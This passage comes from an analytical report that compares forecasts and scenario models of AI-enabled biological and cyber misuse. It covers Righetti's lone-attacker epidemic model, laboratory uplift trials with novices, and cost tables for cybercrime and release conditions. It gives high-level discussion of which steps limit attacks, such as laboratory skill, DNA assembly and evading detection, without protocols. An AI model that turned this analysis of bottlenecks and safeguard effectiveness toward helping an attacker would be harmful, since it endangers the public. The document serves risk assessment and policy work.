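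The experts also considered safeguards, starting from the assumption that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. The median forecast in that case was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if two measures were in place:

- frontier models have closed weights and protection against jailbreaking (prompting a model in ways that get round its safeguards);
- major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

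The two measures together therefore removed about nine-tenths of the increase. TIME reported the 0.4% alongside the better-known 1.5%, but the correct comparison is with the 1.25%.

The experts may not have distinguished finely between the two assumptions. An AI system that lets half of all non-experts make a live virus seems much more dangerous than one that does well on a troubleshooting test, yet the median forecast was slightly lower for the first system. The study is better evidence that experts expected risk to increase severalfold than that they expected exactly a fivefold increase.

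### Disagreement behind the median

A later survey by the same institute shows how much opinions vary. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in connection with the laboratory trial. The question was slightly broader, covering human-caused outbreaks in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

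When forecasts are spread this widely, the median can be far below the average. If five forecasters answer 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% and the average is about 1.3%. The median has the advantage of not moving much in response to one extreme answer. But if the five opinions deserve equal weight, as in the ransomware simulation, the average is the probability to use when calculating expected annual harm.

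Specialists and superforecasters have sometimes given very different estimates. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* analyses a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, and the median biorisk expert put it at 1%. Only seven biorisk experts answered at the end, and extinction is a much more extreme outcome than an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The two groups gave similar answers in the 2025 study, as did the six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model of a lone attacker.

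Agreement between the groups is weaker evidence if they worked from the same material. For the survey in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) gave all respondents an early version of their report to read. The groups broadly agreed with each other and with the report on the size of the risk, but disagreed about how willing states are to launch worm attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are. Reading the same analysis first may have brought their overall risk estimates closer together.

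### How the forecasts have held up

No epidemic or worm has tested the risk estimates themselves, but some of the forecasts about AI now have answers.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| When will AI enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits? | 2031 (experts), 2029 (superforecasters) | Not yet, according to Halstead and Righetti, but possibly close |
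| What share of novices will complete three laboratory tasks with only the internet? | 12% | 6.6% |
| What share will complete them with the internet and AI? | 27% | 5.2% |

The forecasts for the virology test were far off. Most participants expected AI to take more than five years to match top virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME, and by April, tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had shown that OpenAI's o3 model could do it. AI may have been close to this level when the participants answered. The institute thinks a second capability from the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably arrived as well.

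The forecasts about elite exploits are harder to judge. Elite exploits are attacks on widely used software that spread without any action by the user and give the attacker a high level of control. To meet the survey's condition, a study had to find that access to frontier AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, to develop one. Respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, when frontier models were good at finding flaws but weak at exploiting them. Claude Mythos, which came later, was dramatically better at exploiting them. Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met the condition, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public when they wrote. But they find it difficult to rule out that such a version would meet it, and they describe the 2031 and 2029 medians as conservative.

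In the laboratory trial, the forecasters erred in the opposite direction. They expected AI to more than double the success rate, but it made no significant difference. Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it, while the virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups, so this is only weak evidence that a forecasting record matters more than knowledge of the subject.

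Forecasters have therefore predicted that AI would pass written tests later than it did, and have overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. In a scenario model, these two errors partly cancel. If the assumed practical benefit was too high to begin with, an analyst who responded to the test results by moving a capability's arrival date earlier, but left that benefit unchanged, would make the estimate worse.

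The same problem affects the rise to 1.5%. The condition attached to that forecast came true in April 2025, but the respondents Parry and colleagues surveyed later that year still gave a median of 0.3%, on a question that was if anything broader. The survey didn't re-poll the original panel, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that the experts of early 2025 expected an AI that passed the virology test to be more useful to an attacker than the real ones turned out to be, or that forecasters react less to an actual test result than to a hypothetical one.

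Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results of the trial and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates became much narrower. Some of that narrowing reflects new evidence, but some may come from people moving towards the group, which would make the forecasts more alike without making them more accurate.

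Parry and colleagues also asked what would happen to the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so the risk little more than doubled although the novices' success rate was five times higher with AI. A scenario model that multiplied the laboratory step by five and changed nothing else would give a fivefold increase in risk. The difference could arise if much of the risk doesn't depend on novices. The survey counted accidental releases as "human-caused", for example, and trained scientists already have the laboratory skills. If such sources accounted for 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% and novices for 0.1, multiplying only the novices' part by five would give 0.7%. An analyst has to find out which routes to an epidemic a survey like this one covers before using its probability as an estimate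 of misuse.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. That range is narrow, given that the forecasters had just been wrong by a factor of five and were now making predictions about newer models than those in the original trial.

Analysts would have a better idea of whose judgement to trust if they also asked questions whose answers can be checked regularly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI-caused catastrophe and included a question about financial losses from cybercrime. New cybercrime figures appear every year, so analysts could eventually give more weight to the people who forecast them well.

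## What do the models say about biological misuse?

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, built a scenario model of a biological attack in which an individual, or a group of up to five people, recreates a known virus and releases it to start an epidemic. The attackers take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. In the model, an outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

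He chose such "lone wolves" because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. The model leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that don't spread between people, such as anthrax. He therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems of the same ability.

### Six parameters

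The model multiplies six numbers:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

The last column of the table gives Righetti's own rating of the evidence for each.

| Parameter | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A: actors | People with a given level of training and enough money for the equipment | High |
| L: laboratory success | Share who could recreate a virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered | Low |
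| O: operational success | Share of those people who could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding detection | Medium |
| R: radicalisation | Share who would spend at least a month on such an attack in a given year | Low |
| E: escalation | Probability that a released virus kills more than 10,000 people | Low |
| D: damage | Average deaths if it does | High |

A × R corresponds roughly to the attempt rate N in the formula N × P × h, L × O × E to the success probability P, and D to the harm per success h.

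He estimates the first four parameters separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with enough money. He puts E at 20% and D at 2.5 million deaths for all three groups, with or without AI.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
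| L without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| L with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| O | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| R without AI, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| R with AI, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Attacks per year without AI (A × L × O × R) | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| Attacks per year with AI | 0.012 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

Without AI, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives 20,100 biology PhDs who could carry out the attack. At 0.3 attacks per million such people a year, they would release a virus 0.006 times a year, or about once in 166 years. The three groups together account for 0.0087 attacks a year without AI. A fifth of those become epidemics, so the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.17%, or one in about 580 years. With AI, the total is 0.069 attacks a year and the probability is 1.4%, or one epidemic in about 73 years.

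This result depends on the definition of O. Righetti labels O in his summary table as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but where he derives it, he defines it as the share who succeed. His arithmetic supports the second definition, because he applies 65% to the 33,000 biology PhDs who could do the laboratory work and gets about 22,000 who could also manage the rest. If O were instead the share caught or stopped, the baseline would still be 0.17%, by coincidence, but the figure with AI would be 2.4%. Some of his tables also put O at 26% instead of 33% for the two groups without PhDs, which would give a baseline of 0.16% and a figure with AI of 1.1%.

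### Where the values come from

Much of the estimate for A comes from official statistics. US universities award about 2,600 relevant biology PhDs a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 to include earlier graduates whose skills are still relevant, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000, which he rounds to 100,000. He then settles on 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

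L depends heavily on how long people keep trying. He estimates that 32% of would-be attackers who put in one month of work would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Combining these estimates, he finds that 63% of the expected successes come from the few who would work at it for at least a year. To raise L much, an AI system would therefore have to help beginners within the first three to six months, before most of them give up.

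He based his estimate of O on other difficult crimes. About 20% of recorded attempts to acquire a biological weapon succeeded, compared with 18 of 23 elaborate heists. He then raised his estimate because people who can do the laboratory work are probably more capable than the average plotter.

For STEM graduates, he sets R at 0.03 per million a year, between the 0.01 he inferred from past terrorists and the 0.1 he took from attempts to assassinate US presidents. He sets it ten times higher for biology PhDs, who are more aware of the option and more likely to think they would succeed.

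E is the product of three judgements: a 40% chance that any known virus design could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds up to 20%. The specialists he surveyed split into two camps on the first judgement, so he gave their answers little weight.

The estimate of D is based on natural epidemics. Most of the sources compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Much of the average therefore comes from these rare, very large epidemics.

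### What the AI-assisted case assumes

Righetti defines the AI-assisted case by the results of two hypothetical studies. The first is a randomised trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of STEM graduates to recreate an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. In the second, STEM graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of security specialists rates at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

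Only the rise in L for STEM graduates, from 1% to 11%, comes directly from the first study. The other changes are his judgement. He assumes that a system this helpful would also double the laboratory success of biology PhDs, raise that of untrained people tenfold, and double the share of people without PhDs who try. In the next table, the changes are applied one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Annual probability of an epidemic |
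|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.17% |
| L for STEM graduates rises from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| L rises for the other two groups | 0.81% |
| R doubles for people without PhDs | 1.4% |

The effect that a trial could measure accounts for only about a third of the increase. The shares depend on the order in which the parameters are changed, because the parameters are multiplied together, but the appropriate figure for a reader who accepts only the trial result is 0.57%.

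He keeps O the same in both cases because he thinks two effects roughly cancel. AI would help people with planning, but the people it newly enabled to do the laboratory work would on average be less capable than those who could do it without AI. If AI instead gave no help with planning and the newly enabled people succeeded outside the laboratory half as often as the rest, the annual probability would be about 0.8%.

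The AI-assisted case also changes who poses the risk. Biology PhDs account for 70% of the baseline risk, even though STEM graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1. With AI, the PhDs' share falls to 18%, and STEM graduates account for 63%.

Another scenario assumes that AI or another technology also discovers new dangerous viruses. The simulated annual probability rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the typical death toll rises from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mainly because D increases from 2.5 million to 10 million.

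### Simulated medians and expected deaths

Righetti's published results differ from the products above because he ran a Monte Carlo simulation and reported the medians. Eleven reviewers (six subject specialists and five superforecasters) also gave estimates. The ranges in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| | Annual probability without AI | Annual probability with AI | Deaths per year without AI | Deaths per year with AI |
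|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the point values | 0.17% | 1.4% | 4,300 | 34,000 |
| Righetti's simulation | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| Six specialists only | 0.2% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.08%–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

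Multiplying uncertain numbers can raise the average while leaving the median unchanged. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10. Each has a median of 1 and an average of 3.7. Their product also has a median of 1, but its average is 13.7, because the case where both factors are 10 contributes more to the average than all the other cases combined.

Righetti mostly uses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of a value follows a bell curve. Their long upper tail makes the average higher than the median. Some of his point values are medians, and others are closer to averages. His range for R, 0.03 to 3, has a median of 0.3, which is his point value. His range for D, 0.1 million to 10 million, has a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million, and his point value is 2.5 million. Multiplying point values that include such averages gives a higher result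 than the simulated median.

The figures he calls expected deaths, 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, are the medians of his simulations, whereas expected annual harm is an average. A rough lognormal fit to his published ranges puts the averages about four times higher, at around 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it. He values the difference between the medians, 12,000 deaths, at about $100 billion a year, but a decision based on average harm would need a larger number.

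### How the reviewers' estimates compare

The reviewers thought AI would make less difference than Righetti did. The six specialists estimated that it would raise the number of people able to carry out the attack from 75,000 to 350,000, while Righetti estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000. Their median probability tripled, while his rose sevenfold. Their median for deaths rose by only 40%, but it need not rise in proportion to the median probability, because each figure is the median of a separate set of answers.

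The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before giving their own numbers. He acknowledges that this gave them more information but also anchored them to his views. The agreement on the medians is therefore weak support for his estimate. The disagreement between individuals is more informative because it remained despite the anchoring. For several parameters, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's.

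### What drives the uncertainty

Righetti attributes the wide ranges mainly to the radicalisation rate among biology PhDs and the chance of an extremely severe epidemic. His own ranges allow a rough check of this. R and D each vary by a factor of 100, while for PhDs L varies by a factor of ten and E by four. If the parameters are independent and lognormal, R and D account for about three-quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the PhDs' contribution. L accounts for about a tenth of the variance for PhDs and about a fifth for STEM graduates.

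Tests of AI systems can't measure how many people want to start an epidemic, so even a perfect laboratory trial would leave most of the uncertainty in place. Righetti thinks government agencies with secret information might narrow the range of estimates for that number, but he expects progress on R to be harder than on the other parameters.

The parameters also amplify each other's effects. When he raises only L for STEM graduates, to 10%, the median stays below 10,000 deaths a year. When he raises only their R, to one person per million, it stays below 33,000. When he makes both changes, it exceeds 100,000. An AI system that made the attack easier and also drew attention to it as an option would be much more dangerous than one that did only one of these.

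### Is practical skill still the barrier?

The main technical dispute is about L. Some specialists Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle to recreate a virus outside their specialty. Others thought most novices could do it with online resources.

Sceptics such as Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasise tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and from mentors and can't easily write down. Experiments often fail for reasons that no protocol mentions, and new students can need months to get a procedure to work, even under supervision. If the sceptics are right, an AI system that knows everything in the literature still can't supply what a novice lacks. Their opponents reply that many of the case studies they rely on date from the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, commercial kits and better protocols have simplified much of the work, and video tutorials show techniques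 that once required a teacher. They also point out that talent varies, so the average student's results are a poor guide to what the most able attacker could do.

Two groups have tested in real laboratories whether AI helps people do biological work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience. Their task was to make bacteria produce a protein, which is a common and harmless procedure. Five participants had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a 2024 model, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

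If AI made no difference, groups this small would still show a gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The paper reports four successes with AI and three without after a second attempt, but its account of the individual attempts adds up to only two without. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and draw no statistical conclusion.

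Their observations are still useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told participants to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem went away with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, whose outcome the forecasters in the previous section had tried to predict. Righetti is one of the paper's two senior authors. The 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models of summer 2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. All the models ran without the filters that normally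 block dangerous requests.

Three core tasks represented the process of making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing virus particles. Four of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%), and five of 76 succeeded without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At the upper end of the interval, 17% of people would succeed with AI, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. That difference is more than ten percentage points, so the main result doesn't quite rule out an effect as large as the one in Righetti's threshold.

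The researchers later combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the rate for the three core tasks together by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, so the results are consistent with no effect. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance. But it fits other signs of a modest benefit, such as the AI group being ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked.

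The trial's results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching a technique helps more than reading about it. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. But growing cells was expected to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, and 55% of participants with only the internet succeeded. Among those with AI, 69% succeeded. This was the clearest sign of a benefit from AI on any task, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

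Participants had more trouble assembling DNA than expected. They had to choose the right components, and the AI models often gave wrong answers. The failure was partly due to a lack of knowledge, which better models could correct. Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialised in biology already make fewer such errors. The result is therefore weaker evidence that manual skill is a lasting barrier than it appears from the headline figures.

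### Putting the trial into the model

The laboratory trial measured something close to L for people without a biology PhD. The next table applies the trial's estimates for the three core tasks to both groups without PhDs and leaves everything else at the baseline.

| Effect of AI on L for people without a PhD | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| 0.69 times (lower end of the interval) | 0.16% |
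| 1.32 times (central estimate) | 0.19% |
| 2.35 times (upper end) | 0.24% |

The central estimate adds about 0.017 percentage points, or roughly 400 expected deaths a year if an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. Using the typical-task figure of 1.42 would give 0.20%. Either way, the change is small compared with the rise to 1.4% in the AI-assisted case.

The change is small partly because biology PhDs account for most of the baseline, and the trial didn't include them. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions, so they may gain more from AI than novices do. If AI doubled L for PhDs, as Righetti assumes in his AI-assisted case, that alone would add 0.12 percentage points, seven times as much as the central estimate for novices. An analyst would therefore learn more about current risk from a trial with trained biologists than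 from another trial with novices.

In the control group, which worked without AI, 6.6% of the novices completed the core tasks, whereas Righetti puts L for STEM graduates at 1%. Replacing his value with 6.6% would raise the baseline from 0.17% to 0.40%, a much bigger change than the measured effect of AI. But the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask participants to join the tasks into one process. They also paid people to keep coming, and the average participant attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Righetti's estimate also covers people who would give up after a month or two.

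The calculation will also go out of date quickly. Nearly all the laboratory work used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. It is best read as an estimate of the effect of mid-2025 systems on beginners with four hours of training in how to use them.

### Trials of written plans

Other trials ask participants to plan an attack on paper. These trials are cheaper and safer than laboratory work, and they bear mainly on O, because specialists can judge whether a plan would get past the obstacles outside the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early RAND trial assigned 15 teams to work with or without the models of summer 2023. The two groups' plans didn't differ significantly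 in quality.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them current or former Amazon staff, ran a larger trial on a model before its release. Participants had a little relevant education but no degree in the subject. Some wrote plans with the model from the start, and others wrote them without it. Part of the second group then revised their plans with the model's help on another day. This design separates uplift in writing a new plan from uplift in improving an existing one. Specialists who didn't know which group a plan came from rated its accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success.

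Some of the model's instructions received ratings as high as an expert's would, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks, not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. A developer that looked only at answer quality would have reached a more alarming conclusion. The paper similarly criticises earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on the judgement of expert testers and having no control group.

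| Trial | AI models | Task | Result for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Summer 2023 | Written plans | No significant difference |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | Laboratory work, 10 people | 3 of 5 succeeded at first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models from three companies | Laboratory work, 153 people | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
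| Gupta and colleagues | A model before release | Written plans | No confirmed material uplift |

None of these results meets either of Righetti's two thresholds, but they don't rule out that a newer model would meet one. The trials of written plans are also weak evidence of whether anyone could carry the plans out, because a plan that specialists rate highly may still fail at the first step that needs practice.

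### Is the evidence strong enough for a number?

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues declined to give a figure for biology. They wanted a "floor", a minimum threshold for expected harm that would apply to every developer and that outsiders could audit, but they found the evidence "too thin" to support one. They proposed provisional numbers for cyberattacks, though they describe the success probabilities and several other inputs as their own illustrative assumptions.

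Their refusal is consistent, even though both fields require a good deal of guesswork. The cyber calculation can start from estimates of annual cybercrime losses, although the true total could be several times higher or lower, but there is no such total for epidemic terrorism.

Righetti's ranges support their caution. Suppose a regulator set the floor at 5,000 expected deaths a year. His range for the AI-assisted case runs from 1,200 to 305,000, so an auditor couldn't say with any confidence whether a system that passed both his tests was above or below the floor. Two auditors could also reach opposite conclusions by choosing different values of R, and neither could show the other was wrong.

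His model is more useful for estimating relative risk. E and D have the same values with and without AI, so they cancel in the ratio of the two results, as does any error that affects R equally in all groups and both cases. Based on the medians, the increase in annual probability is about sevenfold for Righetti, sixfold for all the reviewers and threefold for the specialists alone. These figures are much closer together than the estimates of deaths, but a regulator couldn't turn a threefold increase in a baseline that nobody can measure into an enforceable limit on deaths.

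## What do the models say about cyber misuse?

Cybercrime happens millions of times a year, so an estimate of what AI adds can start from past losses. The largest cyberattacks are harder to estimate because only a handful are on record, and the yearly cost of fraud and ransomware gives little indication of when the next one will come. Two of the published models mainly cover ordinary cybercrime, and another covers computer worms that destroy data.

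### What cybercrime costs now

Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti estimate a baseline of roughly $500 billion a year, with an interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined global spending on cybersecurity with a British survey of businesses and an American survey of individuals, both scaled up to the whole world. The total covers direct losses and the costs of response and defence, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

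Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, about one-thirtieth of the $500 billion figure. Anterola and colleagues argue that a threshold based only on reported losses would greatly understate the harm, so they use the larger figure but treat it as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

### Ten kinds of attack

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, using the product N × P × h for each. They then estimated how much harm would follow if anyone could use a system as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through a public service. For each kind of attack, the added harm is

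q × N₀ × P_AI × h

N₀ is the current number of attempts per year, and q is the number of extra attempts AI makes possible, as a share of N₀. P_AI is the probability that each extra attempt succeeds. The harm per success, h, stays the same.

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year | Success now | Harm per success | Baseline harm (billions) | Extra attempts | Success of extra attempts | Added harm (billions) |
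|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 | 20% | 12% | $19.2 |
| Common malware | 20 million | 10% | $20,000 | $40 | 15% | 12% | $7.2 |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 17% | $250,000 | $85 | 15% | 20% | $15.0 |
| Ransomware, smaller firms | 500,000 | 20% | $550,000 | $55 | 10% | 30% | $8.25 |
| Ransomware, large firms | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 | 10% | 60% | $12.0 |
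| Data theft, large firms | 25,000 | 50% | $4 million | $50 | 10% | 60% | $6.0 |
| Unknown flaws, well-defended targets | 2,500 | 20% | $50 million | $25 | 5% | 1% | $0.06 |
| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 10% | $500 million | $35 | 5% | 1% | $0.18 |
| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18 | 2% | 0.2% | $0.01 |
| National-scale attacks | 12 | 10% | $10 billion | $12 | 2% | 0.1% | Under $0.01 |
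| Total | | | | $500 | | | $67.9 |

In the phishing row, AI adds 16 million attempts to the existing 80 million. At a 12% success rate, 1.92 million of the added attempts work, and at $10,000 each they cause $19.2 billion in harm.

Only two inputs, the $500 billion total and the 60% success rate for attacks on large firms, rest directly on outside evidence. The 60% is the share of test runs in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a practice network. Anterola and colleagues assumed everything else in the table. They chose the baseline rows to add up to $500 billion, so raising one row means lowering another.

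Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, and this measured 60% success rate has a modest effect on the result. It is used in only two rows, which together contribute $18 billion. With only ten runs, the 95% interval is about 26% to 88%, which would put the total between $58 billion and $76 billion. A system that never completed the attack would still add $49.9 billion, because the assumed effects on phishing, fraud and other high-volume crime don't depend on the test.

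Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success probability for attacks on large firms a second way, by multiplying the probabilities for each stage of an attack in SaferAI's ransomware model. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the first estimate of 60%, and they don't resolve the difference. Using 8.4% would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

More importantly, the table counts only the extra attempts and leaves out any rise in the success rate of attacks that criminals would have made anyway. If the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts also rose from 10% to 12%, they would cause another $16 billion in harm. Applying the same change to the first six rows adds $96.5 billion and brings the total to about $164 billion. The paper's general formula allows for this effect, but the calculation omits it.

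The bottom of the table also fits the historical record poorly. It implies six infrastructure attacks a year that cost $3 billion each, and slightly more than one national-scale attack a year that costs $10 billion. But according to Halstead and Righetti, the two plausibly most expensive cyberattacks in history cost about $1 billion and $10 billion. These rows add almost nothing to the $67.9 billion, but the error makes the table unsuitable for estimating catastrophes.

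### How release conditions change the total

Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the system is released. The factor is 1 for public access and 2 for open weights. Open weights have the higher factor because users can copy the system, modify it and remove its safeguards. Filters on a public service reduce the factor to between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the attacker.

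For a service limited to vetted customers, the factor ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who will seldom pass an identity check, to 0.09 for the most capable states, which can set up front companies.

| Release | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
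| Public service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public service with filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

All these factors are assumptions too. Measuring them would require data on how often false identities pass the checks, how often users bypass the safeguards, and how well the developer protects the weights from theft. Anterola and colleagues therefore calculate what the safeguards would have to achieve. To bring $67.9 billion below $1 billion, a developer must cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. In principle, an auditor could test whether the developer had done so.

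The paper takes its $1 billion threshold from laws such as California's SB 53, which apply it to a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from crimes that cost at most $550,000 each. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the yearly total could exceed $1 billion many times over without a single catastrophe. Their firmest conclusion is that public access to such a system would add more than $1 billion a year in losses. That holds across the whole interval for the baseline, and even with the FBI's $16.6 billion as the baseline, which gives an increase of about $2.3 billion.

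### SaferAI's nine scenarios

SaferAI's models follow attacks step by step and let AI change the damage per attack as well as the number of attacks and their success. Murray and colleagues modelled nine scenarios:

- phishing by amateurs;
- data breaches, and the sale of access to hacked networks, by individual professionals;
- attacks that flood a service with traffic, ransomware against small firms, and ransomware against large firms, all by organised groups;
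- sabotage of small and of large infrastructure sites by state-level hackers;
- espionage by the most capable states.

They compared expected annual harm at three levels of AI: no useful help, the best systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that could solve every task in their two benchmarks.

With the systems of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. The hypothetical system, which solved every task, raised the estimates further. For example, it would probably help with the sophisticated exploits needed to attack large infrastructure sites, while the 2025 systems gave little help with these.

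Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. SaferAI's simulated experts, which produced most of the uplift estimates, explained that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. In the earlier example, keeping 100 as the most likely number of gangs but narrowing the range from 50–750 to 50–150 would halve the average and the expected harm. The two falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders these attackers.

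Murray and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the changes among the factors that produced them. The factors in their models multiply, so each factor's share is proportional to the logarithm of its growth. If AI doubled the number of attackers, quadrupled their success rate, doubled the damage and left the number of attempts per attacker unchanged, expected harm would rise 16-fold, or four doublings. The success rate accounts for two of them, or 50%, while the number of attackers and the damage account for 25% each.

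The number of attackers, the success rate and the damage per attack each mattered a great deal in some of the nine scenarios and little in others. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. According to the simulated experts, attackers who try more often run a greater risk of arrest and may lack the infrastructure for more attacks. A test that measures only whether AI helps attacks succeed would therefore miss much of AI's effect on risk, as would a calculation that holds damage constant, such as Anterola and colleagues'.

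There was also no clear sign in the models that AI lets ransomware gangs move up to larger targets. The number of gangs attacking small firms rose, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed. The infrastructure results were mixed because, at the highest level of AI, more attackers turned to large sites but successful attacks rose less there than at small ones.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise readers not to treat them as forecasts or base decisions on the exact numbers.

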